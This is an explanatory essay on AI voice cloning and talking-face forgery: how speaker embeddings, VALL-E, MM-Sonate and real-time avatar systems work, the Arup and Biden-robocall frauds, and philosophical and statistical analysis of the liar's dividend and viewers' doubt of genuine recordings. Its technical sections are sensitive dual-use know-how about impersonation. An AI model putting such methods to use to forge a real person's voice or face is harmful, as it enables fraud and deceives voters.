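A common method of forging a voice uses a network called a speaker encoder. Developers train it to identify which of a large set of people is speaking in each clip. To do this well, it has to disregard the words and rely on what stays the same whenever a person speaks. The developers then discard the names and keep the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final output. This list is called a speaker embedding, and it has the same length however long the clip is. Two clips of one person give similar embeddings, even if that person was not in the training set.

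Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Sonate*, show how a model can use the embedding. Their system first converts the typed sentence into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech, and represents each phoneme by a list of numbers. It then adds the speaker embedding to every one of them:

P′_j = P_j + S

P_j is the list for the j-th phoneme, and S is the embedding. The result specifies which sound to make and in which voice.

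The model turns this into speech by a method called flow matching, which resembles diffusion. In training, it sees mixtures of noise and real speech:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

where x_0 is noise, x_1 is speech in compressed form, and t runs from 0 to 1. As t increases, the mixture moves from noise to speech in the direction x_1 − x_0. The network learns to predict that direction from the mixture and the phonemes. To speak a new sentence, the model begins with fresh noise and takes 20 small steps in the direction that the network predicts.

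Like VASA-1, the system compares an estimate that uses the speaker's details with one that does not, and exaggerates the difference. Qiang and colleagues found that leaving the speaker out with an embedding of all zeros, the obvious method, worked badly. In training, the model had learned to choose any suitable voice when given zeros, so the comparison pushed the result away from random voices but did not correct poor sound. Replacing the zeros with an embedding computed from a recording of background noise made the speech clearer and closer to the target's voice.

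VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, used a different method and needed only three seconds of the target's speech. It converts sound into a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. Each second becomes 75 time steps of eight tokens, so three seconds become 1,800 tokens, each with one of 1,024 possible values. The model learned from about 60,000 hours of English recordings, by more than 7,000 speakers, to continue a sequence of sound tokens so that it matched a given text. A user supplies the three-second sample and a new sentence, and the model speaks the sentence in the voice of the sample. The sample takes the place of a separate speaker embedding.

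VALL-E could imitate a voice from a three-second sample because it had already learned in detail how voices differ, and needed the sample only to identify where the new voice falls among them. Without that earlier training, three seconds would be far too little to learn how a person speaks.

Each method has a drawback. Qiang and colleagues say that continuing from a sample preserves everything about the speaker but does not separate timbre, mood and delivery. A calm sample therefore tends to produce a calm forgery, even if the forger wants the target to sound furious. An embedding allows some control. The most flexible systems also take written directions. In MM-Sonate, for example, a user can combine a recording of the target with a note that the speaker should sound happy or surprised.

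### Typing the words or speaking them

Text-to-speech cloning starts with a typed sentence, and the software decides the pauses and emphasis. It suits recorded messages, and one person can produce any number of them. Voice conversion starts with someone speaking, and the software extracts the words and their timing, drops the speaker's timbre, and produces the same performance in the target's voice. It resembles face reenactment, since a performer supplies the delivery and the target supplies the identity.

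Voice conversion suits live conversation because the performer can answer a question, hesitate or laugh at the right moment, and no longer has to be a gifted mimic. But the performer's accent and habits of speech can still come through, so someone who knows the target well may notice that the manner is wrong even if the voice sounds right. Live conversion also has to process speech after hearing very little of what comes next, whereas software that reads a typed script can plan the whole sentence.

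That difference is shrinking, because software that starts from text has become fast enough for conversation. *Hallo-Live* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a talking face and its speech together from written text, at 20 frames a second with a delay of 0.94 seconds. The slower model it was derived from had a delay about 99 times as long, or roughly a minute and a half. Hallo-Live still needed two Nvidia H200 data-centre cards, so most home computers could not match this speed.

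Like Suwajanakorn and colleagues nine years earlier, Li and colleagues had to deal with the fact that lips move before the sound. Waiting for more audio would have made the delay worse, so their model makes a rough draft of the next moment of speech while still working on the present one. It uses the draft to shape the lips, then discards it and generates that moment properly.

### What systems do in 2026

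Much recent work on talking faces aims to make generation faster. Diffusion is slow because the network has to run many times for each piece of video. Developers now use the slow model to train another that reaches nearly the same result in fewer runs, which is called distillation. *TurboTalk* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of runs to one and made generation 120 times faster. *AvatarForcing* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used a single run, and animated a photograph from incoming speech at 34 milliseconds a frame, or about 29 frames a second.

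Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026), in *AVTR-1*, released software for live video conversations with an animated photograph. It runs in real time on consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre ones. Its motion model produces only 42 numbers per frame, three for head rotation and 39 for the brow, eyes and mouth. The program takes everything else about the face from the photograph.

Kravtsov and colleagues focused mainly on what the face does while the other person is talking. People nod, frown and smile as they listen, and a face that doesn't react can give away a fake. Their model, AVTR-1, therefore takes both people's speech as input. They trained it on 926 hours of filmed conversations, selected from more than 34,000 candidate videos. They then tested whether the other person's speech helped to predict the listener's movements, beyond what the listener's own earlier movements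 already showed. It helped for real listeners and for AVTR-1, but not for ordinary talking-head systems. This test gives better evidence than a comparison of how natural the movements look, because a face can nod convincingly at the wrong moments.

AVTR-1 gets its speech from a separate program, and its developers tested it with two commercial voice services. They work for a company that makes avatars, and the software has obvious honest uses in customer service and teaching.

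Other systems alter live video of a person. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), Vidu S2 can edit an incoming stream frame by frame, whereas Face2Face altered a previously recorded clip.

Video generators go further and produce the entire scene with its sound. *ObamaNet* (Kumar, Sotelo and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to generate a face and speech from text alone, joined three networks in a chain. The first turned text into speech, the second turned the speech into mouth positions, and the third drew the video. The team trained it on Obama, and it worked for him. Errors build up in such a chain because each network works from the previous one's output.

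Current generators create the picture and the sound at the same time. *Découpage* (2026) describes how Google's Veo 3 removes noise from the two together, and lists ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as another commercial system that generates them jointly. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), whose developers released their code and models for anyone to use, has one network for video and another for audio. After every layer, each network can use what the other has produced so far, so the shape of the lips and the sound of the word develop together. In the larger version, the video network has 19 billion parameters, and the audio network and the links between the two have 5 billion each.

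The developers trained the two networks together on 7 million clips. They kept clips of people only if the match between lips and sound scored at least 3 out of 5. The system makes five-second clips with speech from a written description, with or without a picture. In side-by-side comparisons, people rated its speech above that of Seedance 2.0. The developers concede that open systems in general still trail commercial ones in length, resolution and the match between sound and picture. Five seconds is still long enough for a fake clip of a mayor saying that she has agreed to sell the hospital.

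A starting picture fixes the face in a generated video, but a written description of a voice will not reproduce a particular person's. MM-Sonate takes a picture, a reference recording and the words to be spoken, and produces a video in which that face speaks in that voice. Qiang and colleagues, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trained it on 100 million clips with matching sound. They describe it as the first model to generate video and sound together that can clone an unfamiliar voice, and report that its clones match the original voice about as well as those from specialised voice-cloning software. *MOVA* (2026), an openly released model from the following month, also makes a face speak from a picture and text, but does not use a reference voice.

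### What each forgery required

Researchers publish hardware and running times but rarely prices. The only sum of money in the table comes from the man who made a fake call in Joe Biden's voice in January 2024 and described the work to NBC News. A dash means there is no published figure.

| Year | System | Needed from the target | Skill or performance | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Face2Face | A short video clip | A live actor | 20 seconds to prepare, then live | — |
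| 2017 | Suwajanakorn and colleagues | 17 hours of video and real speech | Researchers, who chose some frames by hand | Two weeks to prepare on ten machines, 2 to 3 hours to train | — |
| 2018 | Kim and colleagues | About a minute of video | A filmed actor | 10 to 42 hours to train for each person and background | — |
| 2019 | Siarohin and colleagues | One photograph | A video of someone else | No training for each person | Public code |
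| 2023 | VALL-E | Three seconds of speech | A typed sentence | No training for each person | — |
| 2024 | Fake Biden call | Recordings of his voice | A script and a commercial cloning service | Under 20 minutes | $1 |
| 2024 | Xu and colleagues | One photograph | A speech recording | Live, after 0.17 seconds | Not released |
| 2026 | Kravtsov and colleagues | One photograph | Speech from another program | Live | Public code and model |
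| 2026 | *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* | One picture, or none | A written description | — | Public code and model |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some systems make only a face and others only a voice. Picture quality also rose over the period, so the cost of a forgery of constant quality fell more steeply than the table suggests. Even with "public code", someone still has to own or rent a graphics card and get the software working. The table also excludes the training that made these systems possible.

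The amount of footage needed to forge a face did not fall steadily. *Synthesizing Obama* needed far more than the earlier Face2Face because it learned from Obama's past speeches instead of copying an actor's performance. The amount needed of the target fell only when models could learn from footage of other people.

### Two frauds in January 2024

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but put the doubts aside after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Hong Kong police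 described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

Hong Kong officials later said that the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand from public footage and recordings of the staff, and that the figures on the screen did not really converse with the employee. The fraud therefore needed no live reenactment, though many people had taken the case as proof that criminals could already impersonate a whole meeting live. The fraudsters relied on familiar faces, a plausible request and an instruction to keep quiet, and they deceived an employee who had been suspicious at first.

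The Biden call was simpler. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in what sounded like the president's voice. It used one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign in support of Biden. The state attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call.

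Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the call. The Phillips campaign said it had known nothing about the call. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to make the recording, and Carpenter told NBC News that the job had taken less than 20 minutes and cost him a dollar. Kramer said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

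Investigators traced the call within weeks. In February the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with artificial voices also covers voices made with AI. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges that included voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

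## Why is it a harm that genuine recordings can be dismissed as forged?

When a forged recording deceives someone, as in the Arup fraud, the harm is easy to see. A false denial leaves the genuine recording where it was, for anyone to watch, and many people will not believe the denial. It might seem to harm only the few who do. The argument that it harms many more people draws mainly on Rini and on *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), by the philosopher Don Fallis. In outline, it runs:

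1. Recordings of public events settle disputes that people's word cannot settle, and the chance of being recorded discourages lying.
2. Recordings can do this because a clip of an event is much likelier to exist if the event happened than if it didn't.
3. Cheap forgery narrows that gap.
4. A denial therefore becomes plausible whether or not it is true. It costs almost nothing to make and a lot to answer.
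5. People caught on genuine recordings can then escape the consequences, everyone has less reason to tell the truth, and the loss is greatest for people who have little except a recording to back up their word.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what people know about public life comes from other people's reports. Relying on these reports is reasonable partly because a speaker who is often wrong becomes known as a liar or a fool. Rini argues that recordings strengthen this arrangement, and calls them an "epistemic backstop" ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge).

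Recordings can expose particular false statements, as the Watergate tape exposed Nixon's. Rini calls this acute correction, and it also helps when witnesses are honest but confused. Thousands of people saw the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963, and they disagreed about where the shots had come from. Abraham Zapruder's home film gave investigators an independent record to compare with the witnesses' accounts. But the film may also have misled the investigators. The journalist Max Holland argues that the first shot came before Zapruder started his camera, and that investigators wrongly assumed the film covered the whole attack.

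Rini thinks recordings matter more for the lies they prevent, even when no footage appears, and calls this passive regulation. In May 2017 Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey. Comey said it was retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted on Twitter that tapes of their conversations might exist, then admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who surely knew about Nixon's hidden recorder, so he had reason to expect a tape might contradict any lie.

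The evidence for acute correction, where a recording exposes a particular lie, is better than the evidence for passive regulation, where the chance of being recorded discourages lying. Individual cases show that tapes can expose liars, but Rini only suspects that people lie less than they did before recording became common, and cites no measurement. The claim about passive regulation is also limited to public events, since most people do not expect to be recorded at home.

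Rini worries about a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which a recording that ought to settle the matter fails to because someone says it is fake. Rini imagined a tape emerging late in the 2020 campaign in which Trump seemed to collude with Russian intelligence, and Trump calling it a deepfake. Rini is no admirer of Trump and was ready to suspect him, but would still have seriously doubted the tape because many people had a motive to forge one. The harm therefore extends beyond gullible or partisan viewers, since even a careful viewer inclined to believe the worst would be unable to rely on a genuine tape.

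After enough disputes over whether recordings are genuine, the general distrust that Rini fears would set in, and public figures could stop worrying about being filmed. A recording would then be only as reliable as the person who supplied it, so it could no longer be used to correct testimony. Rini admits that this forecast is speculative. It depends on people extending their doubts about a few famous cases to recordings in general.

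### How forgeries reduce the information in a genuine clip

Fallis uses an account of information by Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies signals. On this account, a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. One way to measure this is

information = log₂ [P(event | clip) / P(event)]

where P(event) is the probability of the event before anyone sees the clip, and P(event | clip) is the probability afterwards. The answer is in bits, and one bit means that the clip has doubled the probability.

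Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that the mayor has privately agreed to sell the hospital. If she has, there is a 50% chance that a clip of her saying so will circulate. If she hasn't, the chance of such a clip depends on how easily people can forge one. These numbers, like all the numbers in the examples below, are invented for illustration. When forgery is hard and that chance is 0.1%, the probability that she made the deal, given the clip, is

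(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 98%

The clip has given the voter 3.3 bits of information. If the chance of a forgery rises to 5%, the same calculation puts the probability that she is guilty at 53%, and the clip gives 2.4 bits. If the chance of a forgery reaches 50%, a clip is as likely to appear when she is innocent as when she is guilty, so the probability stays at 10% and the clip gives no information.

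A genuine clip carries less information when false ones are easier to make, even though the clip itself is unchanged. In *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (Axios, 2019), Fallis said that if deepfakes became cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". A drawing is weak evidence because anyone can draw something that never happened.

This loss can occur even if nobody believes a forgery. The voter at 53% has reasoned correctly but does not know something she would once have learned from the recording. Harris (2022) adds in *Real Fakes* that fakes can undermine knowledge even when they leave a true belief in place. A voter who watches the genuine clip might correctly believe that the mayor made the deal, but lack good enough grounds for that belief to count as knowledge.

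Philosophers disagree about how common fakes must be to threaten the knowledge we get from genuine recordings. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, discusses a driver who passes through a district full of painted barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. His belief that it is a barn is true, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could so easily have been wrong. Duncan Pritchard bases a theory of knowledge on this idea of easy error, which he distinguishes from probable error. Someone with one lottery ticket among millions will almost certainly lose but doesn't know this before the draw, because only a few balls would have to fall differently for the ticket to win. If knowledge works this way, convincing deepfakes could threaten it even while they are rare. Matthews argues that Pritchard cannot reply that viewers seldom see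 a sophisticated deepfake, because that reply relies on probability and would undermine his explanation of the lottery case.

A voter or an editor has the more practical problem of deciding how far to believe a particular clip. The right measure for that is the probability that the clip is genuine, which depends heavily on how common forgeries are.

### What a denial should do to a viewer's belief

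Suppose that a share f of clips of some kind, such as leaked audio of politicians, are forged. A viewer who knows only this should think that an undisputed clip is genuine with probability 1 − f. Suppose also that every victim of a forgery denies it, and that a share g of the people caught on genuine clips deny those too. After a denial, the probability that the clip is genuine is

P(genuine | denial) = (1 − f)g / [(1 − f)g + f]

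For example, if f = 0.2 and g = 0.5, then 20 of every 100 clips are forged, and all 20 victims deny them. The other 80 are genuine, but the people in 40 of them deny them too. Of the 60 denied clips, 40 are genuine, so a denial should lower a viewer's belief that a clip is genuine from 80% to 67%.

| Share of clips forged (f) | Belief before any response | After a denial, if 10% of guilty people deny | After a denial, if 50% deny | After a denial, if all deny |
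|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 29% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 33% | 50% |

Suppose that everyone shown in a forged clip denies it, as do half of the guilty people shown in genuine ones. If 1% of clips are forged, a denial lowers a viewer's belief that the clip is genuine only from 99% to 98%. The liar's gain is better measured by comparing denial with silence. Only guilty people stay silent in this model, so silence should make the viewer certain that the clip is genuine. Denying instead reduces that certainty to 98%, a gain of two percentage points for the liar. When 20% of clips are forged, denying reduces it to 67%, a gain of 33 points. If there were no forgeries, the liar would gain nothing by denying.

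Denials are most believable when few guilty people make them, but this tempts more guilty people to deny, which makes denials less believable. Once every guilty person denies, a denial carries no information, because viewers would hear one whether the recording was genuine or forged. Belief in the recording then stays at 1 − f, which is 80% in the example. The remaining doubt comes from the existence of forgeries, so viewers cannot remove it by ignoring denials.

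False denials also hurt the victims of real forgeries. If guilty people never denied anything, viewers could trust every denial. If 20% of clips are forged and 10% of guilty people deny genuine ones, a denial has a 71% chance of being true. If all guilty people deny, the chance falls to 20%. Other people's false denials therefore make it harder for a politician such as Michal Šimečka, whose voice really was forged, to be believed.

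A viewer's belief depends on their own estimate of f, which may be wrong. If only 1% of clips are forged but frequent warnings have convinced people that 20% are, they will give a disputed clip a 67% chance of being genuine when the correct figure is 98%. This example illustrates Chesney and Citron's worry about public education. Real audiences will not follow the formula exactly, since they also care who is speaking and whose side they are on.

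The model leaves out other evidence, which often settles a dispute. A denial multiplies the odds that the clip is genuine by g, so in the example they fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If an independent witness then confirms the conversation, and is ten times as likely to do so if it took place as if it didn't, the odds rise to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. A denial therefore does little to the credibility of a clip of a crowded meeting, but much more to that of a clip with no other evidence to support it.

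Easy forgery can weaken supporting evidence too. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm and pulling her away from the candidate. The campaign said no camera had caught it, though more than 100 reporters were present. Journalists then found two recordings from different angles. Rini points out that the second was persuasive because everyone assumed that nobody could forge a matching video so quickly. If a forger can produce both angles in an afternoon, a second recording is much weaker evidence.

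### Who pays to answer a denial

A military commander shown giving an unlawful order can claim in one sentence that someone cloned his voice. Dashti writes that answering this claim may require the original file, the device that made it, the platform's records, specialist software, laboratory analysis and an expert to explain the results. The denial can help the commander even if nobody ends up believing it, because it can delay a case, force an expensive argument between experts, and lead judges to give the footage less weight. He also gains from the time spent debating the question in public, and Rini imagines rival experts arguing on television for days over a half-blink.

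Large institutions usually have the resources to answer a claim that a recording is fake. Dashti notes that defence teams, victims' representatives, witnesses and local journalists may not. They are also more likely to have footage with gaps in its history. Messaging apps can strip out metadata, the information in a file about when and how a device made it. Reposting separates a clip from its source, and platforms sometimes delete violent footage before investigators can save it. These gaps arise without any forgery, but someone who wants to call the clip fake can point to them.

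Detection software does not yet close this gap. According to anlen and Wojciak in *TRIED*, a standard for judging detection tools proposed by the human rights group WITNESS, the tools still underperform in real use by people who gather and check information on the front line. They are hard to get and interpret, and they often fit local conditions badly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes the wider harm as an "epistemic tax" on government, business and everyday life. People may reasonably respond to convincing fakes by discounting all digital evidence, and then only those with resources can provide proof.

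Rini adds in a footnote that people disbelieved out of prejudice in the nineteenth century had little means of proving their word, whereas phone videos of American police brutality against Black people have sometimes let such groups confront a public that did not believe them. If an officer and a bystander disagree, many listeners will believe the officer, but the bystander's video can correct that. When the officer can call the video fake, the bystander loses more than the officer would if the roles were reversed. I think this is the strongest reason to treat the liar's dividend as an injustice as well as a nuisance.

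### Were recordings ever trustworthy on their own?

Rini's argument assumes that watching a video has been something like seeing an event for oneself, with no need to trust anyone, and that deepfakes will end this. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, objects that people could always rely on a social practice, as well as seeing for themselves or taking one person's word. Habgood-Coote takes the example of a thermometer from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg. Someone who reads a thermometer does not trust any particular person, but the reading is worth believing only because people design, calibrate and maintain thermometers properly. On this view, footage deserves belief when the people who film, edit and publish it follow sensible rules and others penalise them if they don't. Some people already broke these rules with misleading cuts, false captions and altered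 speeds. Deceptive deepfakes add to the rule-breaking and make recordings less reliable by some amount, which Habgood-Coote calls a "quantitative downgrade".

Habgood-Coote also draws on the history of photographic fakery to argue that if forgery made recordings worthless, photographs would have been worthless for much of their history, which hardly anyone believes. In the 1860s William Mumler used multiple exposures to make portraits in which the sitters' dead relatives seemed to appear as ghosts, and sold them. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert faked scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's defeated revolutionary government, by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real Communards. He sold the results as prints and postcards. Film-makers used toy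 boats to represent naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and in the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated scandals with staged composites.

*Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* argues that people were right to be sceptical of pictures and written accounts before photography, and that they can be sceptical of realistic images again.

The history shows that forgers have always existed, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely a forgery of any particular event was. Appert needed actors, background photographs and skilled retouching. Someone caught in a stranger's snapshot could not plausibly have claimed that a workshop had produced it overnight. In 2023 Habgood-Coote could still argue that a good deepfake took a large collection of images, technical knowledge and often a skilled impersonator, and could cite a crude 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky in which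 the head sat off-centre on the neck. That part of the case no longer holds because forgery has become easy.

Rini gave four reasons to doubt that people would adapt to deepfakes as they did to Photoshop. First, recordings grip people more than photographs do, so losing trust in them would be more of a shock. This is the weakest reason, because people might equally keep trusting a more gripping medium for longer. Second, software can produce a forgery in reply to a particular challenge, as in the Lewandowski case. Third, the software is fast enough for propagandists to flood the public with conflicting videos until people give up judging and believe whatever suits them. Fourth, photographs may have kept their credibility because video was available to check them. When a photograph from a 2019 rally seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger, a journalist who wondered if it was doctored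 looked for a video. If Rini is right, continued trust in photographs is poor evidence that trust in video will survive, because there is nothing similar to check video against.

The history also suggests that recovery is slow. In the 1880s, "fake" was a neutral word for journalists' technique of adding colour to a story. The historian Andie Tucher traces how it became a term of abuse by the late 1890s, as reporters began to define themselves by their commitment to facts, and how news photographers later did the same. Composites were still appearing in the *Evening Graphic* decades afterwards. Habgood-Coote hopes that communities can police deepfakes in a similar way, and cites a 2014 campaign by Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett that used the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts pretending to belong to Black people. But an anonymous forger, unlike a newspaper photographer,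 cannot be dismissed for cheating. Harris (2024), in *AI or your lying eyes*, argues that detection software can succeed only if people trust the institutions behind it, and that such trust is scarce. A remedy based on professional norms also depends on that trust.

Losing trust in recordings also does harm while people adjust. Rini observes that in rich countries nobody alive grew up without recordings, so nobody has practised the habits by which people once judged conflicting reports. Those habits might not suit instant global communication either. Even someone who thinks people have always trusted recordings too much could therefore expect a bad few decades.

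Other critics accept that deepfakes do some damage but think it may be small. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) accepts that deepfakes may make false positives, clips of things that never happened, more probable, but concludes that the threat might still be negligible. It compares video with animal signals. Predators benefit from avoiding brightly coloured prey even though some harmless species copy the colours, as long as the copies are not too common. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argues that deepfakes can do major harm in liberal democracies with sophisticated mass media only under quite special conditions.

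The model gives these critics considerable support. When 1% of clips are forged and half of guilty people deny, a denial lowers the probability that a clip is genuine by about one percentage point. The critics may well be right about a televised speech, which many cameras recorded and a live audience saw, but a leaked recording of a private dinner is easier to forge, and often there is nothing to compare it with. Sorell's conclusion also applies only where there is a strong press, and many people who depend on phone footage live where there isn't one.

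Despite these objections, Rini's claim that recordings act as a check on what people say still holds, since Habgood-Coote disputes only how they do so. Fallis's claim that forgeries reduce the information in genuine clips also holds, and Habgood-Coote accepts it as a downgrade. It is still easier to deny a recording than to answer the denial, because neither the history of fakery nor the role of social practices makes denials harder to issue or easier to refute.

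Recordings have never worked without people having to trust one another, and the prediction that they will suddenly become no better than paintings as evidence has lost most of its support. Even if recordings became just another kind of testimony, they might still be useful, because, as Habgood-Coote notes, people can also check one another's accounts. More likely, recordings will gradually lose value as evidence, severely for some kinds of clip and trivially for others. The loss will also affect some people more than others, just as photography has always benefited some people more than others. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers set up film and its processing for white skin, which often left darker faces hidden in shadow.

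### Who should have to prove it

When both sides in a dispute know that a forgery is possible, someone has to carry the burden of proof, and a denial can shift that burden without any evidence. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out that a person confronted with a recording can call it AI-generated to create reasonable doubt or to make the other side verify it. The tactic extends the old defence that somebody else did it, and a newer version in which defendants blame malware for what investigators found on their computers.

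One possible rule would require whoever presents a recording to prove it genuine as soon as anyone objects. A liar could then make the other side pay for all the forensic work just by objecting. The rule would also exclude much genuine footage from war zones, where the original phone may be lost and the person who filmed may be dead. The opposite rule would require the person in the recording to prove it false. Victims of forgeries could rarely do this, because the forger has the original files. In a criminal trial, this rule would also make defendants prove their innocence, and the treaty governing the International Criminal Court forbids its judges to make an accused person rebut anything.

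Dashti proposes an intermediate rule for that court. The side presenting a clip first gives a basic account of where it came from. Anyone who wants the judges to examine it more closely must then give a concrete reason to doubt that clip, beyond the fact that AI exists. If they do, the judges decide how much more checking is justified. The accused never has to prove that the clip is false, and the prosecutor must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

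In the model, this is sensible as well as fair. Anyone can deny a recording, so if every guilty person does, a bare denial should not change what the judges believe. Liars find it harder to give a reason that others can check, such as proof of having been in another city that day. Suppose 20% of clips are forged, and half of the real victims can give such a reason but only 5% of the liars can. A checkable reason should then lower the judges' belief that a clip is genuine from 80% to 29%.

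A threshold for challenging a recording as forged can fail a poor defendant who really is the victim of a forgery but has no expert and no access to the original. Dashti would keep the threshold low enough for such a person to meet. It can't depend on finding a flaw in the picture, since a good forgery may not have one. A clean file history can establish that nobody has changed a file since investigators collected it, but not that the file was genuine when someone first uploaded it.

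Outside court, no judge decides whether a recording is genuine, and viewers are poorly placed to check for themselves. Harris, in *Synthetic Media Detection, the Wheel, and the Burden of Proof*, compares their position to an ancient puzzle. They need a reliable test to pick out genuine recordings, but to know that a test is reliable, they need some recordings they already know to be genuine. Harris thinks that detection software is especially vulnerable to this problem. Secure records of where a file came from are less vulnerable, but they still leave users with a lot of checking to do. Most people will not do this for every clip they see, so they will rely on a newspaper, a court or a friend to do it. A liar who has already persuaded his supporters to distrust newspapers and courts therefore has less to fear when one of them confirms that a recording is genuine.

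## Do viewers now doubt genuine recordings?

The liar's dividend depends on viewers being ready to doubt authentic recordings. When asked to judge clips, people mistake many genuine ones for fakes, about one in seven in some recent studies and more than one in three in others. But they mistake at least as many fakes for genuine clips, and in most tests of video they show no general bias towards disbelief. Some warnings about deepfakes make people more likely to disbelieve clips. The effect on trust in the news looks small.

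### Being better and being more suspicious

A viewer who judges an authentic recording to be fake raises a false alarm. False alarms can do harm even when nobody lies, as with the video of Ali Bongo. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of forging a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports that the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

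People who start to catch more forgeries may have become better at telling true from false or only more sceptical, a distinction Goldstein and Lohn drew. Suppose a voter watches 100 genuine clips of politicians and 100 forged ones. She catches 50 of the forgeries and raises 16 false alarms. Then she reads an article about deepfakes and watches another 200 clips, again half of them forged. If the article made her better at spotting forgeries, she might catch 69 and still raise only 16 false alarms. If it only made her suspicious, she might also catch 69 but raise 31 false alarms. A researcher who counted only the forgeries she caught could not tell these outcomes apart. Her total score would also be misleading, because suspicion alone would raise it from 134 to 138 without making her any better at telling genuine clips from forged ones.

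Psychologists separate the two with a pair of measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of forgeries the viewer catches, and F is the share of genuine clips she wrongly calls fake. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 16% becomes −1, 31% becomes −0.5, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells forgeries from genuine clips, and is 0 if she is guessing. The criterion, c, is positive if she leans towards answering "genuine" and negative if she leans towards "fake".

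The voter starts with a d′ (ability to tell genuine recordings from fakes) of 1 and a c (bias toward judging recordings genuine) of 0.5. Suspicion alone leaves d′ at 1 and lowers c to 0. Learning raises d′ to 1.5.

The harm suspicion does also depends on how common forgeries are. In experiments, usually half the clips are fake. If only 10 of every 1,000 clips in the voter's feed are forged, her new suspicion leads her to catch seven forgeries instead of five, but also to reject about 150 more genuine recordings.

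### How often people reject genuine clips

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes related to health, the environment or entertainment. Half came from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and half were real footage on matching topics. Participants judged 63% of the genuine videos correctly and 62% of the generated ones. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.66, a little better than guessing, and their average response bias (c) was 0.02, almost neutral. On this evidence, people reject genuine clips mainly because they can't tell them from generated ones, and only to a small extent because they presume video is fake.

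Participants were neutral on average, but the standard deviation of c was 0.41. Someone one standard deviation more suspicious than average, with average sensitivity, would reject about half of all genuine clips, while someone one standard deviation more trusting would reject about a fifth. Part of this spread must be chance, because each participant saw only nine clips of each kind. Still, a liar does not need to persuade the average viewer, and suspicious viewers are the easiest to convince that a genuine recording is fake.

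Xue and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own performance. On average, they placed themselves 13 percentile points too high. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, which is worse than guessing. People who were too sure of their individual judgements leaned slightly towards calling videos human-made, so overconfidence was associated with believing videos rather than doubting them.

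Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found almost the same accuracy on genuine footage, 64%, among 87 viewers with no professional experience of AI or video production. The viewers judged 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and landscapes, half of them real. They detected 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 49% of the real clips that software had extended beyond the edges of the original frame, and 43% of the clips generated from text alone.

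Viewers in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues took 36% of the real clips for AI and 43% of the AI clips for real, and slightly under half of their answers were "AI-generated". These averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that viewers lean towards assuming a video is synthetic. Viewers did lean that way with nature footage, judging genuine clips correctly only about 48% of the time. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that AI tends to produce flawless landscapes, and if viewers have learned this, a real landscape on a fine day may look artificial to them.

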